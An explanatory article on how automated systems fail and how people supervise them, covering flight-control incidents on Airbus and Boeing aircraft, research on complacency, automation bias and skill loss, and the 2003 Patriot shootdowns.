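The Airbus A330 had the redundancy that MCAS lacked, with three vanes, three ADIRUs and three primary flight control computers. On 7 October 2008, an A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 303 passengers and 12 crew. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), one ADIRU began sending intermittent false values (spikes) for every quantity it measured. Two minutes later, the flight control computers pitched the aircraft down.

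Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine* (2025) traces the spikes to the ADIRU's processor, which was packaging and labelling its data incorrectly. It could, for instance, label an altitude as an angle of attack. The ADIRU's self-test missed the fault, so the unit marked the false numbers as valid and sent them to the flight control computers.

The flight control computers had a second defence. Dark Reading's *Software Bug Triggered Airplane Dive Emergency* explains that they normally averaged the angles from two ADIRUs. If the values differed too much, the computers discarded them and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds, so a single short spike had no effect. They also compared both values with the third ADIRU's, and permanently rejected a unit whose value stayed wrong for more than a second.

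The weakness was that after the 1.2 seconds, the computers went back to using the current average, even if a new spike arrived at that moment and was included in it. With a true angle of about 2 degrees and a spike of about 50, the average would be 26, far above the angle at which the wing stalls. Envelope protection and a related function then commanded the elevators to lower the nose.

Flight Safety Australia reports that the computers blocked the captain's first attempt to pull his stick fully back. The pitch-down command lasted less than two seconds, FlightGlobal notes, but it threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. A weaker pitch-down followed nearly three minutes later. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were hurt, 12 of them seriously. The ATSB found that at least 60 passengers were seated with their belts unfastened, and that people without belts were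 injured at a much higher rate. The crew diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia, and landed safely.

The computers' actions and the captain's were both reasonable given the information behind them. If the aircraft had been close to a stall, lowering the nose would have been correct and pulling back could have been fatal. The pilots could see the horizon and knew the aircraft had been flying level, but they had no immediate way to make the computers use that information.

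This was the only known case of the flaw causing a pitch-down in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, so the filter was generally effective, but its designers had misjudged one pattern of bad data. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008* lists among the contributing factors a safety assessment from the 1990s that had not fully considered frequent spikes from an ADIRU. More testing with ordinary failures would probably not have revealed the problem, because the spikes had to come at almost exactly a particular interval to trigger it.

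Airbus first gave crews a procedure for switching off a faulty unit. It then redesigned the algorithm so that false data from any one ADIRU could no longer affect it, according to the ATSB's *Angle of attack processing algorithm*. The ATSB never established why the ADIRU failed. It considered a high-energy particle from space but did not have enough evidence to decide.

### The A320 elevator computer

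That possibility came up again on 30 October 2025, when JetBlue Flight 1230, an A320 flying from Cancun to Newark, pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth air. Early news reports described a sharp loss of altitude, and AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* (2025) gave an early count of 10 injuries. The NTSB's preliminary report, reproduced in *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), gives a loss of only about 100 feet and minor injuries to 18 passengers and four flight attendants. A quick enough pitch-down can throw people out of their seats even if the aircraft loses little height.

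The A320 has two elevator aileron computers, or ELACs. JetBlue's fault report named the second as the source. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigators, the BEA, reports that the pitch-down lasted four or five seconds and probably occurred as control switched from one ELAC to the other. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the flight path. The crew diverted to Tampa and landed without further trouble.

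On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data that the flight controls needed. Its alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), identified the problem in only one combination of hardware and software, the ELAC B computer running version L104. Airbus warned that, in the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Earlier software on the same computer did not have the weakness.

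The mechanism is a "single event upset", in which one high-energy particle changes a 0 to a 1, or the reverse, in a memory cell or processor. Daniels, an engineer who has worked on safety-critical software for nearly 45 years, suspects this happens quite often at cruising altitude. Error-correcting memory repairs many of these changes, but not those inside the processor. Other channels can also outvote the affected one. On the landing gear system of the Airbus A380, Daniels and his colleagues added protection in software by storing three copies of each critical value, so that the program could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from the others.

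In the University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025), the space scientists Keith Ryden and Clive Dyer pointed out that radiation on 30 October was normal for that altitude, which casts doubt on Airbus's emphasis on intense radiation. A solar event raised radiation to almost ten times normal only on 11 November. A particle could still have caused the upset, because some reach aircraft all the time. But if ordinary radiation was enough, the weakness was worse than a vulnerability to rare solar storms, and the more important question is why the software let one corrupted value reach the elevators.

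Nobody has answered that publicly. The NTSB's preliminary report calls the software's design a possible contributing factor. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134*, dated 8 July 2026, still describes a malfunction of the ELAC only as a "possible contributing factor". Daniels offers what he calls a guess, that L104 introduced a function that other channels did not check and that lacked enough protection in the software. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update designed to protect against in-flight loss of control* reports that Airbus had intended L104 to help prevent loss-of-control accidents.

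On 28 November, the European and American authorities ordered airlines to replace or modify the computers before the next flight. They did not wait for proof because every aircraft with L104 had the same weakness. They allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a maintenance base. On many aircraft, technicians could load the previous version, L103+, but others needed different computers. RNZ (2025) reported that about two-thirds of the affected jets needed only the software change.

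By 1 December, according to Airbus (2025), fewer than 100 of about 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed the work. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 American aircraft, of which about 550 might need the change, and estimated three hours of labour per aircraft, costing $255. The estimate did not include parts or cancelled flights. Even so, the decision was fairly easy, because an older software version with a long record was available and the worst case was the loss of an airliner. EASA's July 2026 directive also lets airlines install later versions that Airbus has approved.

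### Authority, override and warning

These cases suggest that a single maximum figure is a poor measure of software's authority. MCAS moved the stabiliser slowly and by a limited amount, but it could do so repeatedly. The A330's computers moved the elevators much faster, but for less than two seconds. A designer therefore has to limit how fast and for how long the software can move a surface, and how often it can repeat the movement.

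It is sensible to limit MCAS's authority so that a pilot can always overpower it, because MCAS only adjusts how the aircraft handles. The choice is harder for envelope protection. Airbus generally uses hard limits, which the pilot can't exceed while the system is working normally. Boeing's fly-by-wire aircraft, such as the 777, have softer limits that a pilot can exceed by pulling harder. Soft limits would help a pilot who knows that a sensor is wrong, but they would also let a frightened pilot pull a healthy aircraft into a stall. The low rate of loss-of-control accidents among fly-by-wire jets doesn't show which kind of limit is safer, because it covers aircraft with both.

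An override is useful only if the crew can recognise the need for it and operate it in time. MCAS had two overrides, the trim switches and the power cut-out, and the Ethiopian crew used both. After cutting the power, they had to trim the aircraft with a hand wheel, which by then they couldn't turn. A manufacturer should therefore test an override with the failed sensor, false warnings and high speed that pilots would face.

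The crew also need to know what has failed. A "fail-silent" unit stops sending data when it develops a fault, which is usually desirable because other units can take over. The A330's faulty ADIRU instead kept sending wrong numbers marked as valid. The 737 MAX was supposed to alert the crew when its two vanes disagreed, but on most aircraft the alert didn't work because the software had linked it to an optional display. Boeing discovered this in 2017, before either crash, and planned to correct it in a later update.

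Shutting down a function when sensors disagree also removes the protection it provided. The 737 MAX can fly safely without MCAS, so shutting it down is a reasonable response when the two vanes conflict. A third source of angle-of-attack data would let the computers identify the faulty one. European regulators pressed Boeing to add a third source, and in December 2022 the US Congress required that the MAX fleet eventually have one, along with a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning. Instead of another vane, the third source could be a computer's estimate of the angle of attack from other measurements, which would also make it less likely that the same ice or bird would disable every source at once.

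## Why people supervise reliable machines badly

To use an override, a person has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is and take over competently. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes all three steps harder, and that the problem can get worse as the machine improves. Later researchers studied several mechanisms separately. Complacency is monitoring a machine less carefully because it usually works. Automation bias is following a machine's advice, or failing to act because it gave no warning, despite available evidence to the contrary. Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about what the machine is currently set to do, and skill loss is the decline of abilities that people no longer practise.

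### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Engineers automate the tasks they can specify in advance, which tend to be the easier ones. The operator has to do the tasks the engineers could not work out how to automate, watch the machine, and take over when it fails.

People are bad at watching machines that rarely fail. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where very little happened for more than about half an hour. Engineers can add an alarm, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators log the readings doesn't help much either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, using more information, the person cannot check each one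 as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Taking over is even harder, because manual skills fade without use, particularly the sense of when to move a control and how far. After years of monitoring, a once-skilled operator may perform like a beginner and be unable to tell a continuing fault from the effects of their own clumsy corrections. They will also lack an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that picture. An operator who has to take over in an emergency may have only seconds, and needs more skill and fewer other tasks than usual.

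Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If ice builds up on a wing, an autopilot holding altitude will keep raising the nose as the aircraft slows. The pilot may first learn of the problem when the autopilot disconnects close to a stall.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the most operator training, because their operators rarely had to intervene. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her time were relying on skills their supervisors had learned as manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

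Airliner accident rates suggest that automation makes flying safer overall. Bainbridge's claim is about the failures that remain, which people are less prepared to handle. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends her argument to the engineers who try to control human error. They tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability, although their own procedures and training would rarely succeed if people didn't adapt them to the circumstances. The Lion Air crew who survived the MCAS fault the evening before the crash are an example of such adaptation.

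### Complacency

The first experiment to measure complacency came ten years later. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simple simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants were supposed to catch those.

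For some participants, the routine always caught the same percentage of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, it alternated between the high and low percentages every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation behaved consistently caught about a third of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about four-fifths for people whose automation kept changing.

In a second experiment, participants had nothing to do except monitor, and they caught the failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. Complacency in this simulation therefore seems to have come from how people divided their attention. When they had other work, they paid less attention to the task that seemed to need no supervision.

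The psychologist Neville Moray argued that someone who seldom checks a reliable machine may be using their time sensibly, and that even a person who checks at the ideal rate will miss some failures. A single missed failure therefore doesn't show that a pilot was complacent. An investigator would have to show that the pilot checked less often than the risk justified. The experiment probably understates the problem in real aircraft, because its participants met failures repeatedly within two hours, while an airline pilot may meet a particular autopilot failure once in a career, or never.

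### Automation bias

Complacent operators fail to look at their instruments. Operators affected by automation bias may have the correct information on the screen and still go along with the computer. They make omission errors when they miss a problem because the computer did not report it, and commission errors when they follow a wrong instruction from the computer that other instruments contradict.

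Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Skitka also gives the design and results in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students steered a simulated aircraft with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button each time the aircraft passed a point on a map. Half also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

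The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Almost a quarter of the students followed all six. They guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so overestimating the aid does not explain their errors.

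Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the result as a warning about modern cockpits. But the students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it, so the aid prevented more errors than it caused. Whether it is worth using depends on which events people miss, since five more correct responses to routine events would not make up for one missed fire.

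Skitka then tested whether a second person would help, using 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. The pairs made just as many errors of both kinds. The second student also had to solve multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties, and lacked an airline crew's training in cross-checking. But the bias also persisted in two-person crews of professional pilots in a parallel simulation. This weakens one argument against single-pilot airliners, though a co-pilot does much more than watch for missed warnings.

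In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts are prone to both complacency and automation bias, and that the two overlap because both depend on attention.

### Mode confusion and Asiana 214

An autopilot or autothrottle has many modes, and the same action by the pilot can have different effects in each. The current mode appears as a few letters at the top of the main flight display. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots on a simulated flight and found that the pilots often did not check these letters after selecting a mode or notice when the mode changed by itself.

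Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, approached San Francisco in clear weather on 6 July 2013. The radio beam that normally guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service for construction work, so the crew had to judge the descent by eye. The captain at the controls had nearly 10,000 flying hours but was still training on the 777, and an instructor sat beside him.

According to the NTSB's report (2014), the aircraft was too high, and at about 1,600 feet the captain selected a mode called flight level change, apparently to descend faster. That mode takes the aircraft to the altitude the crew has entered. They had already entered 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, so the aircraft began to climb. The captain disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In flight level change, this put the autothrottle into "hold", which leaves the thrust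 where the pilot has set it.

The captain believed the autothrottle would maintain the speed, as it does in most other modes. Instead, the speed fell from the target of 137 knots to 103. The crew recognised the problem at about 200 feet but did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, too late to stop the tail from striking the sea wall in front of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

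Mode confusion explains why the captain expected the speed to hold, but not why none of the three pilots in the cockpit checked the airspeed, which was displayed throughout. The NTSB listed the crew's poor monitoring of airspeed among the causes, along with the captain's unintended deactivation of automatic speed control. It also found that the autothrottle's complexity, and inadequate explanations of it in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training, had made the mistake more likely. Boeing maintained, correctly, that the aircraft had worked as designed, but mode confusion is difficult to deal with because it can occur without any component failing.

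### How flying skills fade

The NTSB found that Asiana encouraged its pilots to use as much automation as possible and gave them few opportunities to fly by hand. Researchers disagree somewhat about which skills pilots lose when they rarely fly by hand.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues switched off a simulator's automation in stages. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that 16 pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator while the researchers counted significant deviations from the correct speed, altitude or course. With the autopilot off, the pilots still had a flight director, which shows them where to point the aircraft. When the researchers switched that off too, the pilots had to work this out from basic instruments.

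Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that the pilots still controlled the aircraft and scanned the instruments well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that a pilot without automation has to build a mental picture of the flight and keep updating it, which he called "flat-out intellectual work".

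Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) also found a weakness in manual control. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reports that Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school. The sample was larger than Casner's, and a precision approach is a demanding test of fine control, which could explain why the results differ. Pilots may keep enough skill to control an aircraft safely while losing some accuracy. Haslbeck and Hoermann compared pilots who already had different amounts of practice, so their result doesn't prove that practice caused the better flying.

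Private pilots face similar problems, often with less training. *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* (Walsh, 2026) reports a warning published on 16 November 2026 by the General Aviation Joint Safety Committee, an American group that studies accidents outside the airlines. The committee estimates that about 40 light aircraft a year fly into terrain while under the pilot's control, and that about half of these accidents are fatal. More than 75% happen in daylight. The committee named reliance on autopilots and declining hand-flying skill as contributing factors, and warned that an autopilot can conceal ice, a fuel imbalance or a faulty sensor. Some of these autopilots hold a course without information about the terrain ahead. The committee's figures don't show how many accidents automation contributed to, and it credits newer cockpit technology with reducing these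 accidents overall.

Skills can also fade because an organisation sensibly spends less on maintaining them. Gan and Gan model an organisation in which people and an automated checker both look for errors. Human skill adds less when the checker is better, so the organisation spends less on keeping its staff skilled. In their numerical example, the organisation with the best checker finds 99.3% of errors while the checker works, compared with 86.8% for the organisation with the worst. When the checker fails, the organisation that had the best one initially finds only 21.5% of errors, while the other finds 75%. The gap narrows to six percentage points within ten periods as the organisation that lost the best checker retrains its staff.

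These numbers are assumed, not observed in a real organisation. With the same figures, the better checker would still find more errors in total unless it was unavailable at least 19% of the time. Relying on it can therefore be reasonable, but it would be wrong to count the organisation's staff as a backup. The closest real-world evidence Gan and Gan cite is from medicine. After doctors began using AI to help find growths called adenomas during colonoscopies, they found at least one in 22.4% of unaided procedures, down from 28.4%. The study was observational, so changes in patients or effort could account for some of the fall.

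### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. According to the BEA's final report (2012), ice crystals blocked the pitot tubes, which made the airspeed readings inconsistent, and the autopilot and autothrust disconnected. The flight control computers switched to "alternate law", a set of rules without the usual protection against a stall.

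The aircraft was still flying normally, and holding its existing pitch and thrust would have kept it safe. Instead, the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but he didn't recognise the stall either. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, killing everyone on board.

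Skills that the crew had never acquired explain more of this than complacency does. Neither co-pilot had trained for unreliable airspeed at high altitude or practised flying by hand there, where the thin air makes an aircraft easier to over-control. Complacency explains little, because the crew noticed the disconnection at once and took over within seconds. The false readings lasted only about a minute.

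Automation bias may have contributed. The flight director disappeared and reappeared several times and at some points showed nose-up commands. The BEA thought these indications might have persuaded the crew that they were doing the right thing. There was also a form of mode confusion. The BEA found that crews could have difficulty understanding what they had lost in the change to alternate law.

The stall warning then made the correct response, lowering the nose, look wrong. When the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, and the warning stopped. It returned when the co-pilot lowered the nose and the readings became valid again.

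The BEA also examined earlier flights on which similar aircraft had lost their airspeed readings at altitude. Those crews kept control, although few followed the official procedure. An average crew could therefore survive the failure, but the airline had done little to prepare this crew for it.

### Which decisions to leave to people

If automation makes people worse at taking over, designers might do better to automate less. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) looked for this trade-off in 18 experiments comparing degrees of automation. They counted automation as greater if it did more of a task, or if it extended from gathering and analysing information to choosing and carrying out an action. For each experiment they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if performance always rises with automation and −1 if it always falls.

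The average correlation between the degree of automation and routine performance was 0.51, so more automation usually helped while it was working. The correlation was −0.34 for performance after the automation failed and people had to do the task themselves. These correlations measure how consistently performance rose or fell as automation increased, but not by how much.

The trade-off appeared sharper when the computer went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that spanned this change, the correlation for performance after a failure was −0.90. That figure has been given a lot of weight for how little evidence supports it. Only two of the six experiments had measured performance after a failure, and researchers who worked on the meta-analysis had run both. Most of the 18 studies also used students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can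 predict how people will perform with complex real systems, which they think differ in kind from simple ones.

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), an experiment on simulated weapon release, gives some independent support. In one condition, the computer found and identified the target and the pilot decided whether to fire. In another, the computer did everything. Pilots responded faster to a separate monitoring task when they made the firing decision. This is a reason to leave people part of the decision even if the computer could make it, but having that part doesn't help a Patriot crew whose computer has mislabelled the target.

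### Which remedies work

Manual practice is the most obvious remedy, and several regulators already encourage or require it. The FAA urged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand more often. Gan and Gan report that government auditors found in 2016 that the agency was not in a good position to determine how often pilots were doing so. American airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in their type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. Since 2019 they have also had to practise handling unreliable airspeed readings and full stalls in a simulator. Nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to keep their active status.

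There is fairly good evidence that practice improves manual flying, but nobody has shown how many accidents a given amount of practice prevents. A count of landings is also a poor measure of the mental skills that Casner found weakest. To practise those skills, pilots would have to switch off the flight director or the map as well as the autopilot, preferably in good weather or a simulator.

Adaptive automation moves work between the person and the machine during the task. *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues) describes it as a way to keep the benefits of automation while reducing complacency and loss of awareness. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) later tested a simple version in the laboratory. People who took back an automated monitoring task for ten minutes in the middle of a long run caught more of the automation's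 failures afterwards. In an aircraft, a system that kept changing who was responsible for what could itself cause mode confusion, so a scheduled handover that the crew expects seems safer than one the computer initiates.

The evidence for better displays is weaker than their popularity suggests. Skitka added the word "Verify" to every instruction from the computer aid, and it made no difference to either type of error. Onnasch and her colleagues found no sign that clearer displays reduced the trade-off, but they had too few studies to rule it out. A display that supplies missing information could help more than a reminder to look. After the Air France crash, the BEA recommended that regulators consider requiring a direct display of angle of attack, which would have shown the crew that the aircraft was stalled. That is a plausible remedy for one kind of confusion, but a frightened pilot would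 still have to read the display.

Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often just to keep people alert, because operators would stop trusting it and might repeat all of its work themselves. She cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse for this reason. Making the computer fail deliberately only during training avoids this problem. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) let some trainees experience a diagnostic aid's mistakes and only told the others that mistakes could happen. The trainees who had experienced mistakes later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, but still not completely.

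Simply telling or training people to check a machine helps less. Skitka told one group of students that they must verify the aid's instructions, which had no significant effect. Another group learned about automation bias and how to avoid it. They followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training, but they missed just as many events that the aid didn't announce. It is apparently easier to teach people to question a computer's instructions than to notice events it fails to report.

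### Who takes the blame

If most people would monitor a reliable machine badly, it seems unfair to blame the person who was monitoring it when it failed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Similarly, an operator who had only limited control absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology and its manufacturer. Air France 447 is one of Elish's main examples, because public accounts concentrated on the pilots' mistakes and paid less attention to how automation had shaped them.

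With some designs, a manufacturer can name a person as the final safeguard, assume that this person will respond within seconds, and then blame an accident on their slow response. Making this assumption saves the manufacturer the cost of a second sensor or a redesign.

Air France 447 is a less convincing example than it first appears, because an operator can share responsibility with a manufacturer without taking all of it. Other crews had kept control after the same kind of failure, so this crew could have prevented the crash, even if their training and the aircraft's warnings made it harder. The BEA also criticised training, cockpit indications and the way the industry had handled earlier pitot failures, much as the NTSB criticised Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training.

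Operators may also make more errors if they are relieved of responsibility. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer automation-bias errors if they knew beforehand that they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In the earlier experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map tended to make more errors. Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns that a computer can act as a "moral buffer", which lets people feel less responsible for what they do through it.

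Accountability can improve checking only if the person has something to check and enough time to check it. The Asiana crew could have read their falling airspeed for most of the flight's last minute, but the Lion Air crew didn't know that MCAS existed.

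## How automated air defence decides to fire and how it errs

A Patriot crew is even less able than an airline crew to check the computer's information. The object on the screen is tens of kilometres away, often in darkness or cloud, and nearly everything the operators know about it comes from the same computer that is recommending the shot. They can err by firing at a friendly or civilian aircraft, or by letting an attacker through.

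### One engagement, step by step

Suppose a Patriot battery's radar detects a short-range ballistic missile 90 kilometres away, approaching at 1.5 kilometres a second. Unless it is stopped, it will hit in 60 seconds. The table shows the engagement in round figures, which are invented but realistic in scale. It assumes that the interceptor averages 1 kilometre a second and must meet the missile at least 15 kilometres away.

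| Step | What happens | Seconds after detection |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The radar picks up an echo | 0 |
| Tracking | The computer joins successive echoes into a path | 0 to 5 |
| Classification and IFF | The computer compares the speed and path with those of known threats, and the battery sends an IFF query | 5 to 9 |
| Ranking | The computer predicts the point of impact and assigns a launcher | 9 to 10 |
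| Decision | The operator approves or vetoes the launch | 10 to 35 |
| Interception | The interceptor flies out and meets the missile | 35 to 50 |

The radar first has to separate a real echo from noise, rain and birds. It shows many false targets if its detection threshold is too low, and misses small or distant objects if the threshold is too high. One echo gives only a position, so the computer needs several to work out speed, height and heading. Interference from another radar can produce a convincing track with no object behind it.

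The system classifies an object mostly by its speed and path. A ballistic missile falls steeply, faster than most aircraft can fly, along a curve that gravity largely determines. An anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's own transmissions, flies fast and fairly straight towards the radar. Aircraft are usually slower, and they turn. But a jet descending towards an airfield behind the battery can look much like an anti-radiation missile for several seconds.

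A correct reply to the IFF query is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. Transponders break, crews sometimes load the wrong code, and airliners can't answer the secret military codes. Missiles don't reply either, so the query can't distinguish a missile from a friendly jet with a broken transponder.

After the computer ranks the threats, the operator must approve the launch in semi-automatic mode, or can veto it in automatic mode. Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, notes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that an operator can also abort the interceptor in flight, which here would add up to 15 seconds.

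In this example the operator has at most 25 seconds to decide, and less if several missiles arrive together. The crew cannot wait to see whether one interceptor works before firing another. Even if the battery launched at second 10, the interceptor would not reach the missile until second 40, five seconds after the last useful moment to launch another. Crews therefore often fire two interceptors at a ballistic missile almost together. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second would take six minutes to cover the same 90 kilometres, which leaves time to call headquarters or see whether the aircraft turns.

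Earlier American air defences used a separate command computer to recommend which battery should fire at which target. Patriot moved some of that logic into the weapon itself so that a crew could handle more targets, according to *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005). A contractor's engineer told Hawley that Patriot's automatic firing logic was adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space. No friendly aircraft fly there, and a commander facing a nuclear attack would accept a high risk of mistakes. Patriot, however, covers lower airspace that both sides' aircraft use.

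When Patriot entered service in the 1980s, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews switched to it in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud missiles left too little time to use any other mode. Scientists later disputed how many Scuds Patriot had destroyed, but Hawley reports that the Army was very confident in the system after the war.

### Why reducing one error tends to raise the other

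Missiles and aircraft overlap in speed, height and course, so any rule for telling them apart will sometimes be wrong. Suppose the computer scores each track from 0 to 100 for how closely it resembles a missile. Most missiles score high and most aircraft score low, but a diving jet might score 70 and a missile with a patchy track 60. A battery that fires at everything above 50 stops the missile but also kills the jet's crew. Raising the threshold to 80 spares the jet but lets the missile through, and no other threshold would get both cases right.

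IFF rules involve the same trade-off. If crews hold their fire whenever they receive a friendly reply, an enemy who can copy the reply will get through. If they fire at everything that doesn't reply, they will eventually kill someone whose transponder has failed.

The best threshold depends on the cost of each error. Let p be the probability that the object is hostile, H the number of people it would kill if it is, and F the number who would die if the battery shot down a friend. Firing saves lives on average when:

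p × H > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F ÷ (F + H)

If an object is either a missile that would kill 20 soldiers or a fighter with a crew of two, firing is worthwhile when the probability p that it is a missile is above 2 ÷ 22, or about 9%. If the alternative to a missile is an airliner with 290 people on board, p has to be above 290 ÷ 310, or about 94%. This calculation assumes that interceptors always hit, and it counts only deaths in one engagement. Still, it explains why a crew might reasonably fire on fairly weak evidence in airspace closed to airliners, and why doing so under a civil air route would be indefensible.

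Better information can reduce both errors at once. A second radar with a different view, a working transponder or a report from an air traffic controller can distinguish a jet from a missile when the two look alike on the first radar. Commanders can also reserve corridors for returning aircraft, so that an aircraft's position helps identify it.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The United States and its allies deployed about 60 Patriot batteries for the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed how they performed and published an unclassified summary. Patriot's task was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general role against aircraft, although crews could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The board counted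 eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

Early on 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. According to the British board of inquiry (2004), the battery's crew queried the aircraft's IFF and got no reply, probably because the transponder had lost power. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Both men on board the Tornado died.

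The British board found the computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile too broad, because it covered models from around the world, not only those Iraq might have had. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through another battery. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

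The next day, an American aircraft attacked a Patriot battery. Press reports identified the aircraft as an F-16 whose pilot had been warned that a radar was tracking it. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the battery's radar but hurt nobody. The Defense Science Board's summary says only that the battery was mistaken for an enemy missile site. The pilot, not Patriot's automation, chose this target, with the same poor information about where friendly and enemy forces were.

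After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a further check before any launch. They had crews put their launchers on standby, so that the computer could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director, who supervised several batteries from battalion headquarters, told them to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only for them to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.

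The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type that switches on its own seeker as it nears the target's predicted position. The seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 there instead of a missile, and the interceptor killed the pilot. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

Because of the standby procedure, an instruction meant to prepare the batteries made them fire. The tactical director either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure, the same kind of mode confusion that contributed to the Asiana crash. In semi-automatic mode, an operator would have had to approve the particular target first. An Army board later recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

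### What the investigators blamed

The Defense Science Board found three main weaknesses. First, Mode 4, the coded IFF system then in use, performed very badly. It had also done so in many earlier training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. Second, Patriot, Aegis ships and radar aircraft did not reliably share what they saw, so a battery could have little information beyond its own. Third, Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and operators learned to trust the software, an approach suited to a heavy missile attack but not to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

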